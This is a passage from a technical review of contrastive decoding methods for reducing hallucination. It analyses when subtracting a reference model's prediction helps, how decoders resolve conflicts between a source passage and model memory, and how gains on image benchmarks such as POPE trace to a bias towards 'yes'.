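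Their remedy is to remove more from the input for the reference distribution, taking away the image along with the words the model pays most attention to in the prompt and in the text so far. Together with another reference that removes only part of the image, this improved scores for hallucinated objects by 20%. But the inputs to the two predictions now differ in text as well as in image, so the contrast no longer isolates what the image contributes.

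Some convergence is harmless because a word that follows from the preceding text needs no further evidence. The distance at the first token of each new claim would be a better test than the average distance. If that distance is close to zero, the contrast cannot correct the claim.

### Only one thing differs

A contrast amplifies every difference between the two predictions, because the logit gap is a sum:

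`gap(w) = effect of the evidence or skill of interest + effect of everything else`

Suppose a large model has learned that Okafor is the mayor, and the reference is a small model that has learned less about the town and is also worse at producing rare surnames. The large model's extra knowledge adds 1.0 to the gap for "Okafor" and nothing to the gap for "Lindqvist". Its better handling of rare surnames adds 0.5 for "Okafor" and 2.0 for "Lindqvist". The total gaps are 1.5 and 2.0, so the contrast favours "Lindqvist", although the difference in knowledge alone would favour "Okafor".

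Huang raises the same concern about references that researchers weaken on purpose, because the weakened version may have lost ordinary language competence along with the unwanted bias. Differences between layers are also ambiguous. A token's probability may grow with depth because the model has recalled a fact, followed an instruction or become more confident of a mistake. Explaining contrastive decoding as extrapolation further requires assuming that each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size.

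Some references differ in several ways by design. Li and colleagues used a smaller model and hid most of the prompt from it. They also adjusted its temperature, because a low temperature concentrates its prediction on the top token, where they expected more errors. This suited their aim of producing coherent text, where subtracting any kind of bad writing helps, but it would be a poor way to isolate factual errors.

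Removing a document is cleaner, although the instruction often has to change with it. Lee, Park and Lim change one thing at a time, which would work for other references too. Researchers could also measure the logit gaps on text where the missing evidence is irrelevant, such as a polite opening sentence. If the gaps there differed greatly between competing words, the contrast would be measuring something other than the effect of the missing evidence.

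### The supported token gains more

Even a clean contrast has to push in the right direction. Let A be a token that the evidence supports and B a competing token that it does not. With logits in place of log probabilities, the contrast formula becomes

`new logit(w) = main logit(w) + alpha × gap(w)`

Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A gives the change in A's margin, its lead over B:

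`new margin = old margin + alpha × (gap(A) - gap(B))`

The contrast therefore helps A against B only if A has the larger gap. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition for models that answer questions about images, but the condition holds for every method that uses the formula. Only the difference between the gaps matters, so gaps of 3 for A and 1 for B have the same effect as gaps of -1 and -3.

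For a helpful case, suppose a new article reports that Okafor has become mayor, but the model learned in training that Lindqvist was mayor. For a harmful case, suppose a report says that a bridge is made of steel and that the engineers had rejected aluminium. The model assigns steel a high probability even without the report, because most bridges of this kind are steel. The numbers in the table are invented, and alpha is 1.

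| Candidate | Logit with the source | Logit without it | Gap | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor (supported) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Lindqvist | 6.0 | 6.5 | -0.5 | 5.5 |
| steel (supported) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| aluminium | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

In the first case, the margin of "Okafor" rises from -0.5 to 3.0, and its share of the two names' combined probability rises from 38% to 95%. In the second, the margin of "steel" falls from 1.0 to -1.8, and its share falls from 73% to 14%. The report made "aluminium" much more probable just by mentioning it, while "steel" had little room to gain. The plausibility constraint doesn't help, because "aluminium" has more than a third of the probability of "steel" in the main prediction.

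Setting the new margin to zero gives the contrast strength at which the ranking changes:

`alpha = -(old margin) / (gap(A) - gap(B))`

"Okafor" overtakes "Lindqvist" once alpha passes 0.14, and "aluminium" overtakes "steel" once it passes 0.36. Shi and colleagues' settings of 0.5 and 1 would therefore correct the first answer but make the second wrong. An alpha of 0.2 would get both right, but only because "Lindqvist" started with such a small lead.

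The condition compares two tokens at a time. To rank first, A must have a positive new margin over every other token that passes the plausibility constraint, so a contrast can suppress the expected error and still raise a third token above A.

Methods that add a second prediction depend on a simpler condition. In retrieval-augmented decoding, the margin changes by alpha times the difference between the stored logits of A and B, so A only needs to have the higher stored logit. Lango and Dušek's critic multiplies probabilities, so it has to give A the higher score.

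A direct test needs examples in which both tokens are known. The researcher computes the two gaps and counts how often A's gap is larger. Chen and colleagues found that this share ranged from 42% to 98% in one image model, depending on the method. Data sets such as NQ-Swap would allow the same measurement on text, because they supply both the name in the document and the name the model is likely to have learned in training.

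### The two predictions share their errors

Contrastive methods subtract the output of a reference, such as a small model, an early layer or a copy of the model trained on falsehoods, from the main model's output. They assume that the reference makes the same errors as the main model, only larger, so that subtracting it cancels them.

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, put the idea into a simple statistical model. They define a logit's error as its distance from the logit that an ideal model, trained on far more data, would produce. The main model's errors have an average of zero and a spread (standard deviation) of epsilon. The reference model's errors also average zero but have a spread of k times epsilon, with k above 1. In the contrast formula, the ideal logit is multiplied by 1 + alpha and then subtracted alpha times, so it stays as it was, and only the errors change:

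`new error = (1 + alpha) × main error - alpha × reference error`

Tao and colleagues work out two extremes, in which the errors are either perfectly correlated or independent. The general case follows from the standard rule for the variance of a difference. If rho is the correlation between the errors, then

`new variance / old variance = (1 + alpha)² + alpha² × k² - 2 × alpha × (1 + alpha) × k × rho`

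For a contrast strength of 1 and a reference with twice the error spread, the ratio is 4 + 4 - 8 × rho, or 8 - 8 × rho. It falls below 1 only if rho is above 0.875. The table shows the ratio for other correlations and for a weaker contrast, with k = 2.

| Correlation of errors | Variance ratio, alpha = 0.5 | Variance ratio, alpha = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
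| 0.875 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the errors are independent, a contrast strength of 1 multiplies the variance by eight. If their correlation is 0.75, which most people would call strong, the variance still doubles. A weaker contrast is safer, since at alpha = 0.5 a correlation of 0.75 is enough to keep the variance from increasing.

A larger k allows a greater reduction in error, as Tao and colleagues suggest, but only up to a point. With perfect correlation, the new error is 1 - alpha × (k - 1) times the old one. At alpha = 1 and k = 3, this factor is -1, so every error stays the same size but changes sign. A reference can therefore be too weak even if its errors correlate perfectly with the model's.

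A reference that is too accurate can also cause the contrast to amplify an error. If the reference makes the same error but half as large, a contrast with alpha = 1 produces 2 - 0.5 = 1.5 times the original error.

The figure of 0.875 illustrates how demanding the assumption is, but a user could not apply it as a cut-off, because real errors need not average zero or have the same spread for every token. An error affects the ranking only if it differs between tokens, so one that shifts all logits equally does no harm.

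Tao and colleagues tested the choice of reference on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on Chinese questions about law, mathematics or logic for two passes through the data, saving a copy after the first. For the main prediction, they built a stronger version by slightly extending the change in the model's weights between the two passes. The three candidates for the reference were the original model, the copy saved after one pass and the fully trained model.

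The fully trained model, whose weights are closest to the main model's, gave the best results throughout. The copy saved after one pass often did no better than the main model alone. The original model, the weakest of the three, often reduced accuracy below that of ordinary training, especially in mathematics. This fits the view that similar errors matter more than a large gap in ability.

The evidence is indirect, though, because Tao and colleagues measured accuracy, not the correlation of errors. A very similar reference also leaves little to subtract. The total improvement over ordinary training was 1.0 to 3.9 points, of which the contrast contributed 0.3 to 2.8 points and the extended weights contributed the rest.

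Nobody can observe the ideal logits, so the assumption can't be tested directly. A substitute is to take questions with known answers and count how often both predictions prefer the same wrong answer. If they usually prefer different wrong answers, subtracting one prediction from the other will mostly add noise.

### Similar wording leads to similar continuations

Methods that look up stored text rely on a different assumption. For retrieval-augmented decoding, Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that contexts with similar embeddings have similar next-token distributions, because nearby words strongly influence what comes next. The nearest-neighbour language model relies on a similar assumption about hidden states.

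The answers to "Who was the first human being to walk on the Moon?" and "Who was the second human being to walk on the Moon?" begin "The first human being to walk on the Moon was" and "The second human being to walk on the Moon was". If each word is one token, the last eight tokens of both are "human being to walk on the Moon was", so their similarity is exactly 1. But the first answer continues with "Neil" and the second with "Buzz".

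Suppose the store contains the answer to the first question, with logits of 32 for "Neil" and 22 for "Buzz". On the second question, the model correctly ranks "Buzz" above "Neil", 30 to 27. Adding half of the stored logits gives 43 for "Neil" and 41 for "Buzz", so the decoder outputs the wrong name. Raising the similarity threshold cannot prevent this, because the match is already perfect.

A longer window would include the word "second", but one word may hardly affect the embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which inserting "not" into a long sentence about university grants reversed its meaning but left the cosine similarity at 0.98. Another version, which changed two words but stayed affirmative, scored 0.96. Longer windows also match less often. When Nguyen and colleagues matched on the whole preceding text instead of eight tokens, Qwen2.5 7B lost more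 than half of its gain over greedy decoding on TruthfulQA.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why no similarity threshold solves the problem. The paper concerns systems that save computation by reusing stored answers for similar questions. Suppose a question that needs a different answer is at least as similar to the stored question as one that needs the same answer. Then any threshold that accepts the valid match also accepts the invalid one.

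Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a system that uses similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The system missed all 56 changes of meaning, including one from "withhold" to "administer" the study drug, where the similarity was 0.96. Changing a single word is often enough to reverse an instruction, whereas a faithful paraphrase may replace most of the words.

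Embeddings do carry some information about such reversals. Frias matched reversals and paraphrases by the number of words they shared with the original. The two best of nine set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher similarity in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The test sets were small and contained whole sentences, not eight-token windows.

The nearest-neighbour language model is less prone to the Moon problem because its hidden states can reflect words further back. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that learning which contexts are similar may be easier than predicting the next word. But a neighbour whose context is similar to the text so far may not answer the question, and Geng and colleagues found that the method can fail even with perfect retrieval.

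The assumption holds better for text that follows a template. *Asymmetric Speculative Decoding* (2026) studies a way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. Adding a similar stored example to the small model's prompt raised generation speed from 87 to 118 tokens per second on 16 calls by an agent whose requests shared a structure. On 16 programming tasks, however, the similarity of two prompts did not predict whether their continuations would agree.

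Pairs like the Moon questions would make a good test of stored answers. A researcher could write contexts that end in the same words but have different correct continuations, then count how often the stored prediction favours the correct one.

### Each answer has one wording

When a model chooses one token at a time, different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 answers correctly when the options are "USA" and "Canada", but picks "Canada" when the options are "U.S. of A." and "Canada". It does so because "U.S. of A." is an improbable string and more common names for the country take most of the probability, not because it favours Canada as the answer.

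To correct for this, they divide each option's probability by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is". This contrasts whole answers, using the probability without the question as the reference. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easy set of science questions.

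A contrast can thus improve multiple-choice scores by compensating for rare wording, even if it does nothing to prevent false statements. This may explain some of the large multiple-choice gains reported for contrastive methods on TruthfulQA.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competing wordings cannot change the result. If the strings outside the listed options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options, the top option would still rank first even if all of that probability went to the runner-up. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, the result cannot change as long as the unlisted strings total less than 0.20.

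In free writing, the unit of comparison also matters. Suppose a model answers the question about North America with "Canada" at 0.30, "USA" at 0.25, "United States" at 0.20, "Mexico" at 0.15 and "America" at 0.10, and each answer is one token. Greedy decoding compares individual tokens, so it picks "Canada". If a contrast moves 0.10 from "United States" to "USA", greedy decoding picks "USA", which is correct, although the total probability of the correct wordings is still 0.55.

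Matching answer by answer would add up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing, giving the United States 0.55 and a clear lead. The decoder would have to produce several complete answers, and a separate step would have to identify which are equivalent. That step can introduce new errors, such as treating "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the state as the same answer.

Working with whole answers also helps when a claim spans several tokens. Suppose an article says that Okafor won the election in 2021 and took office in 2022. The sentence "Okafor took office in 2021" is false, but every word, including the year, has some support in the article, so a token-level contrast may favour "2021". The log-probability gaps of an answer's tokens add up to the gap for the whole answer, but a decoder that picks one token at a time must choose the first word before it can compute the sum.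 If that word begins the wrong name, changing the probabilities of later tokens may, as Huang notes, only produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person.

DAEMON matches the averages of certain measures over many generated texts to those of human writing. This avoids the problem of wording because no single text has to resemble a particular reference output. But the averages can match even when individual claims are false. If a model swaps two people's birthplaces, both biographies are wrong, but the overall frequency of each birthplace stays the same. Catching this error requires at least one measure that checks each text against its own source.

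Researchers could test any of these methods by sampling many answers with and without it, grouping the answers by meaning, and comparing the total probability of the correct group. If only the distribution of probability among wordings within that group changes, the method has changed the wording but not the rate of hallucination.

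## Should the source or the model's memory prevail?

When a document and the model's memory disagree, context-aware decoding always gives the document more weight. This makes sense if the model's knowledge is out of date. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose training data ends in 2022. The model answers that France has hosted the Summer Olympics twice, although a document from July 2024 gives the total as three. But documents can be wrong, and then the method replaces a correct memory with an error. So some newer methods vary the document's extra weight with the amount of conflict or the model's confidence, and others let the model decline to answer.

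### A passage with the wrong year

Suppose a bridge opened in 1986, but a passage says 1968. Without the passage, the model gives "1986" a probability of 0.80 and "1968" 0.05. With it, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40. (The numbers are invented, and each year counts as one token.)

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, write the possible compromises between two such predictions as a single formula:

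`p_new(w) is proportional to p_reference(w)^(1 - tau) × p_main(w)^tau`

Here p_main is the prediction with the passage, and p_reference is the prediction without it. At tau = 0 the decoder uses memory alone, and at tau = 1 it decodes normally with the passage. When tau is above 1, the formula is the usual contrast, with alpha equal to tau - 1. The table shows how the probability is split between the two years.

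| tau | Decoding | 1968 (in the passage) | 1986 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Without the passage | 6% | 94% |
| 0.5 | Halfway between the predictions | 18% | 82% |
| 1 | Ordinary, with the passage | 44% | 56% |
| 1.5 | Context-aware, alpha = 0.5 | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | Context-aware, alpha = 1 | 91% | 9% |

Given the passage, greedy decoding picks "1986", which is true but contradicts the passage. Context-aware decoding switches to "1968" once alpha exceeds 0.09, making the answer more faithful to the passage but less factual.

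### How researchers create conflicts

To measure whether a model follows a passage or its memory, researchers need passages that contradict that memory. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, so a model that still answers "Germany" is relying on memory. On questions like those in the training data, among answers that matched either the original or the replacement, the share that matched the original rose from under 15% to at least 50% as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

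NQ-Swap, the test on which context-aware decoding made large gains, uses this method. It tests whether a decoder can make a model follow a text over its memory, but it counts the passage's answer as correct even though the edit has usually made it false, so a program that always copied the replacement name would get full marks. The edits can also leave clues. Human judges found 84% of the swapped names fluent in their passages, compared with 98% of the originals.

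Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that such clues made models seem more resistant to conflicting passages than they are. In one of their swapped passages, London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." They instead had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different answer. In one of these, Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and a government website is cited as the source. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer, and the researchers kept a question only if the tested model gave its original answer again when shown the supporting passage it had written itself.

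Xie and colleagues found that models readily accepted coherent passages that contradicted their memory when they had no other evidence. When the models also received a passage that agreed with their memory, they tended to keep their original answer. A model's preference therefore depends on how the conflict is presented. Accepting the contradicting passage is sometimes correct. For example, one model wrongly remembered Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, and the passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Xie and colleagues used multiple-choice answers and did not test contrastive decoding.

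### Letting the contrast depend on the conflict

AdaCAD, by Wang and colleagues, keeps the formula of context-aware decoding but sets the contrast strength afresh for each token:

`alpha = JSD(p_main, p_reference)`

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence that DoLa uses to choose a layer, here scaled to run from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no token in common. If the passage barely changes the model's prediction, alpha stays near zero and the decoder makes almost no adjustment. In the bridge example, alpha is about 0.14 if all other years count as one token. That is much lower than the usual settings, but it still puts "1968" ahead with a probability of 53%.

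Wang and colleagues compared the methods on NQ-Swap and on NQ-Synth, a matching set without conflict. To build NQ-Synth, they had Llama 3 70B answer 500 questions from memory and wrote its answers into the passages. The table shows the same model's accuracy.

| Decoding | Conflict (NQ-Swap) | No conflict (NQ-Synth) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6 | 88.2 | 69.9 |
| Context-aware, alpha = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
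| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 | 67.2 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 | 74.6 |

AdaCAD keeps less than half of context-aware decoding's gain when the source and the model's memory conflict, but it avoids most of the harm when they don't. Its strength, alpha, doesn't sharply separate the two sets, since the highest alpha in an answer averaged 0.45 with conflict and 0.28 without.

Across six sets of questions and four models, AdaCAD beat greedy decoding by an average of 2.4 points. Nearly all of this came from NQ-Swap, where it gained 10 to 15 points. On the other five sets, it averaged 0.7 points above greedy decoding for two of the models and about 0.3 below for the other two. Wang and colleagues also tuned a fixed contrast strength for each of these five sets. With Llama 3 8B, this averaged 59.2, compared with 62.6 for AdaCAD and 62.9 for greedy decoding. An adaptive strength is therefore better than a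 fixed one, but there is little evidence that it is better than no contrast on ordinary questions. The evidence is stronger for summaries of meetings, where AdaCAD raised Llama 3 70B's score for factual consistency from 76.7 to 85.1, though a fixed contrast reached 83.9.

COIECD (contextual information-entropy constraint decoding) instead sorts tokens into conflicting and non-conflicting ones. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, start from the observation that natural text is rarely much more or less surprising than the model expects. If a passage agrees with the model's memory, a token's surprise given the passage should be close to the entropy of the prediction without it:

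`|-log p_main(w) - entropy of p_reference| < gamma`

Tokens outside this band count as conflicting. The decoder then scores the two groups differently:

`non-conflicting: score(w) = log p_reference(w) + alpha × gap(w)`

`conflicting: score(w) = log p_main(w) + alpha × gap(w)`

The gap is log p_main minus log p_reference. At the usual alpha of 1, non-conflicting tokens get log p_main, as in ordinary decoding, and conflicting tokens get the score from context-aware decoding.

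In practice, the test differs from this idea. To set the band, Yuan and colleagues apply softmax to the differences between surprise and entropy. The entropy is the same for every token, and adding a constant to every input doesn't change softmax's output, so the entropy cancels out and the test depends only on the prediction with the passage. At their setting, a token counts as conflicting if it has more than a quarter of the top token's probability, as long as at least two tokens do. The least probable tokens in the vocabulary also count as conflicting. The test therefore detects when several candidates have comparable probabilities, whether or not the passage caused this. In the bridge example, both years count as conflicting and "1968" gets 91%, as with context-aware decoding.

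Yuan and colleagues grouped ordinary questions by whether the passage conflicted with what the model appeared to know. The table shows the percentage that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly.

| Questions | Greedy | Context-aware | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, conflict | 38.5 | 40.5 | 39.9 |
| Natural Questions, no conflict | 73.1 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| SQuAD, conflict | 48.8 | 51.6 | 52.0 |
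| SQuAD, no conflict | 80.5 | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| StrategyQA, conflict | 57.4 | 77.3 | 80.3 |
| StrategyQA, no conflict | 96.5 | 89.3 | 90.8 |

COIECD kept most of the benefit of the contrast and, except on StrategyQA, avoided most of the harm. These passages all contained the information needed, but better use of a passage helps little when the passage is irrelevant. When Yuan and colleagues instead used the top passage from a search system, on questions the model could not answer alone, greedy decoding and COIECD both scored 16.8% and context-aware decoding scored 16.2%.

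### Allowing no answer

If neither the passage nor the model's memory contains the answer, adjusting the balance between them only changes which guess comes out. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, add a third prediction, from a prompt that tells the model to decline if it doesn't know. Their method, contrastive decoding with abstention, takes a weighted average of three sets of logits:

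`new logit(w) = m × memory logit(w) + c × passage logit(w) + (1 - m - c) × abstention logit(w)`

The weights depend on how much the real input reduces uncertainty. For both the memory prompt and the passage prompt, the decoder also computes a prediction with placeholders in place of the question and passage. The relative drop in entropy is

`r = max(placeholder entropy - real entropy, 0) / placeholder entropy`

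and the weights are

`m = r_memory² / (r_memory + r_passage)`

`c = r_passage² / (r_memory + r_passage)`

The paper prints the two entropies in the opposite order, which would give more weight to the less certain prediction and contradict the paper's explanation. Suppose both placeholder entropies are 4. If the question lowers the entropy to 3 when the model answers from memory and to 1 when it has the passage, r is 0.25 for memory and 0.75 for the passage. Memory then gets a weight of 0.06, the passage 0.56 and abstention 0.38. If both entropies fall only to 3.2, abstention gets a weight of 0.8. A variant smooths the weights by averaging them with those of the previous token.

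Kim and colleagues tested this on questions sorted by whether the model could answer them from memory, pairing each question with a relevant passage and an irrelevant one. In a quarter of the cases, neither the passage nor the model's memory had the answer, so a perfect method would answer 75% of the questions and decline the rest. The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, calculated from the paper's combined scores. Adaptive contrastive decoding averages the predictions with and without the passage, giving more weight to the more certain one. First-step branching chooses between the three prompts by how certain the first-token prediction is under each.

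| Decoding | Correct answer | Rightly declined | Wrongly declined | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware | 48% | under 1% | under 1% | 51% |
| Adaptive contrastive | 62% | under 1% | under 1% | 37% |
| Abstention prompt alone | 38% | 19% | 29% | 14% |
| First-step branching | 49% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Contrastive with abstention, smoothed | 53% | 15% | 15% | 17% |

Abstention more than halved the wrong answers compared with adaptive contrastive decoding, but it also lowered correct answers by nine percentage points. This would reduce its score on benchmarks that reward guessing. Compared with first-step branching, a much simpler rule, it raised correct answers by four points but gave no fewer wrong ones. Without the placeholder prompts, the unsmoothed version's correct answers fell from 52% to 38%.

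The test also favours methods that use memory. Kim and colleagues kept an irrelevant passage only if the model never answered correctly with it, so ordinary decoding with a passage could get only about half the questions right. They also assumed that every passage was true. A false passage that makes the model certain would get a high weight, and nothing would make the decoder abstain. Longpre and colleagues had already objected that abstaining under conflict only replaces wrong answers with missing ones and does not make a model use the passage.

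### Pulling back towards memory

A decoder can protect a correct memory only if it sometimes moves away from the passage. In Jiang and colleagues' formula, this means a tau below 1, whereas AdaCAD and context-aware decoding never go below 1. Their own method, adaptive regime routing, compares the highest probability in each prediction:

`tau = 1 + JSD if the prediction with the passage has the higher peak`

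`tau = 1 - JSD otherwise`

In the bridge example, the peaks are 0.50 with the passage and 0.80 without it, so tau is 0.86 and "1986" remains the most likely answer at 64%.

Jiang and colleagues tested both directions of conflict. They first asked each model three versions of a question without a passage and kept only the facts it got right every time or wrong every time. They then supplied either a correct passage or one with the answer swapped. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

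| Decoding | Passage right, memory wrong | Passage wrong, memory right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 81.7 | 3.1 | 81.8 |
| Context-aware | 46.0 | 0.4 | 38.8 |
| COIECD | 65.3 | 1.1 | 62.1 |
| AdaCAD | 77.3 | 2.0 | 76.8 |
| Adaptive regime routing | 83.3 | 22.1 | 85.2 |

With greedy decoding, the models already followed the false passages almost every time. Given a passage naming Lyon as the capital of France, all four models answered "Lyon" even without the contrast, though they answered "Paris" without the passage. Most of the harm from a false passage therefore occurs under ordinary decoding, and the contrast had few correct answers left to overturn. These passages were also made by swapping names, so swapping names does not always lead models to keep the answer from memory.

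The older contrastive methods also did worse than greedy decoding when the passage was correct. Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which counts an answer only if it matches exactly. One Llama model correctly named Sudan as the country with the most pyramids but then copied the rest of the sentence, and Qwen 2.5 shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral sometimes produced rows of underscores, much as the contrast promoted "teapot" in the mayor example. The low scores therefore overstate how often these methods chose the wrong fact. Even so, the average gains in AdaCAD's original tests did not carry over to this one.

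Adaptive regime routing recovered about a fifth of the correct memories. When the passage was correct and the memory was wrong, its small average gain came entirely from Llama 3 8B, and the other three models lost two to four points. On four ordinary question sets, it scored about a point below greedy decoding for three of the four models. Qwen 2.5 fell from 60.4% to 48.4% on Natural Questions.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a 2025 method called CoCoA, which is unrelated to the method of the same name that compares continuations. The 2025 method's published formula averages the two predictions, which could protect memory, but its public code adds a further contrast, with tau set to 1.5 by default. In their tests, it preserved fewer correct memories than greedy decoding on all four models.

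### What two predictions cannot settle

Now suppose the bridge did open in 1968, so the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong, but every probability stays the same. Context-aware decoding and AdaCAD now give the correct year, and adaptive regime routing gives the wrong one. Any rule that uses only the two distributions gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

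Confidence can still be a useful guide on average if models are usually more certain of what they remember correctly. Jiang and colleagues found that comparing peaks identified the more reliable source better than measuring the size of the disagreement. But they left out facts on which a model's answers were mixed and cases where both sources were wrong, so confidence may be less useful on ordinary questions. It can also mislead when a model is confident in a wrong answer, as Simhi and colleagues found.

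To do better, a system needs information about the sources, such as who wrote a passage and when. Huang describes a system, ASTUTE RAG, that labels each passage as retrieved or generated by the model and groups passages that agree. Keeping the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions but lowered it by 0.7 on TriviaQA. Agreement between passages is weak evidence by itself, because several may be copies of one article. For questions about images, *CC-VQA* (2026) uses the picture to check retrieved text, giving the system evidence beyond the text and the model's memory.

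In some conflicts, neither side should prevail. *Who's Who* (2024) collects questions about people and things that share a name, so two Wikipedia articles can give different answers and both be right. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) provides human labels for disagreements among real search results, with categories that include outdated information, conflicting opinions and complementary answers. A model should give the newer answer when a page is outdated, but report both views when opinions differ. A decoder that strengthens one source at every token is poorly suited to reporting both.

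## Does the subtraction itself reduce hallucination? The tests on images

It is usually easier to check whether a photograph shows a fork than whether a document or a model's memory is right. Researchers testing models that describe pictures can therefore mark each object in an answer as real or invented and check whether a contrast makes the invented ones less likely. They can also blur the picture without changing the wording of the prompt, so the predictions from the original and blurred pictures differ in little besides the evidence behind them. If subtracting a reference distribution reduces hallucination, the effect should be easy to see in these tests.

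The first papers reported large gains. Later tests traced most of them to other causes, though these tests disagree about some of the methods.

### Counting invented objects

The two main benchmarks use photographs in which people have labelled the objects, mostly from a collection called COCO, which has 80 categories of object. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the picture and half are about absent ones. The absent objects are either chosen at random, common in the whole collection ("popular"), or often found alongside the objects shown ("adversarial").

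On POPE, a "yes" about an absent object is a hallucination, and a "no" about a present one is an omission. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so a model can score higher while hallucinating more.

CHAIR checks a model's freely written captions for objects that are not in the picture. CHAIR-S is the share of captions that mention at least one such object, and CHAIR-I is the share of all object mentions that are wrong. If ten captions contain 50 object mentions, and six of those mentions, spread across four captions, are wrong, CHAIR-S is 40% and CHAIR-I is 12%. A model can lower CHAIR-S by mentioning fewer objects, so the score is more informative when researchers also report recall, the share of the real objects that the captions mention.

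### Four reference distributions

Visual contrastive decoding uses a noisy copy of the picture. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, showed a model a black banana among other fruit. As they added noise, probability shifted from "black" to the usual banana colours, yellow and green. Noise also made models mention more absent objects that are common in the training photographs or that often appear near the objects shown. Leng, Zhang and colleagues concluded that noise brings out the language prior, and that subtracting the prediction for the noisy picture should remove it.

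With alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1, their method raised the F1 score on POPE by up to 7.4 points over ordinary sampling. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right. The method also improved results on MME, a broader test of image understanding, by up to 18% over the same baseline.

Instruction contrastive decoding adds a misleading role to the prompt, such as "You are a confused object detector", without changing the picture. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that such prefixes made the model InstructBLIP invent more objects, for example a person and a fork in a picture of a dog. Even prefixes meant to boost the model's confidence had this effect. On adversarial POPE questions about COCO pictures, the contrast raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 75.8% to 80.9%,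 compared with 79.6% for the visual method.

The other two methods alter the model's internal representation of the picture, which consists of a few hundred visual tokens. Self-introspective decoding keeps only the tokens that get the least attention in an early layer, for example 100 out of 576. AvisC (attentional vision calibration) does almost the reverse, keeping the tokens with unusually high attention and blanking out the rest. Both use the prediction from the remaining tokens as the reference distribution. All four methods use a hand-designed reference, whereas decoupling contrastive decoding learns one from hallucinated responses.

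### A shift towards "yes"

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) re-examined these methods with greedy decoding, so that randomness could not affect the comparison. The researchers measured how often LLaVA 1.5 7B, a common image model, answered "yes". The correct share of "yes" answers is 50%. The last two rows show the reference predictions alone.

| Decoding | Accuracy, random COCO questions | "Yes" answers | Accuracy, adversarial GQA questions | "Yes" answers |
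|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Visual contrastive | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Self-introspective | 87.9% | 42.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |
| Visual reference alone | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| Self-introspective reference alone | 79.0% | 23.6% | 74.2% | 43.1% |

Both references were less accurate than the full model because they answered "no" too often, not because they hallucinated more objects. A model that cannot detect an object tends to answer "no". Subtracting the references' predictions therefore pushes the full model's answer towards "yes". This raised accuracy on the COCO questions, where the full model had answered "yes" too rarely, and lowered it on the GQA questions, where it had already answered "yes" too often.

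Suppose a picture contains no chair and the model correctly favours "no" over "yes" by a logit difference of 1. With the noisy picture, "no" leads by 3. The contrast with alpha = 1 doubles the first lead and subtracts the second, which puts "yes" ahead by 1. The model then hallucinates a chair because the noise increased the lead of "no".

Yin and colleagues then built two methods that push answers towards "yes" without contrastive decoding. The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The second changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On COCO, the second method beat visual contrastive decoding in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of question. On popular GQA questions, where LLaVA 7B already said "yes" about half the time, the second method lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 79.8%, and visual contrastive decoding lowered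 it to 82.5%.

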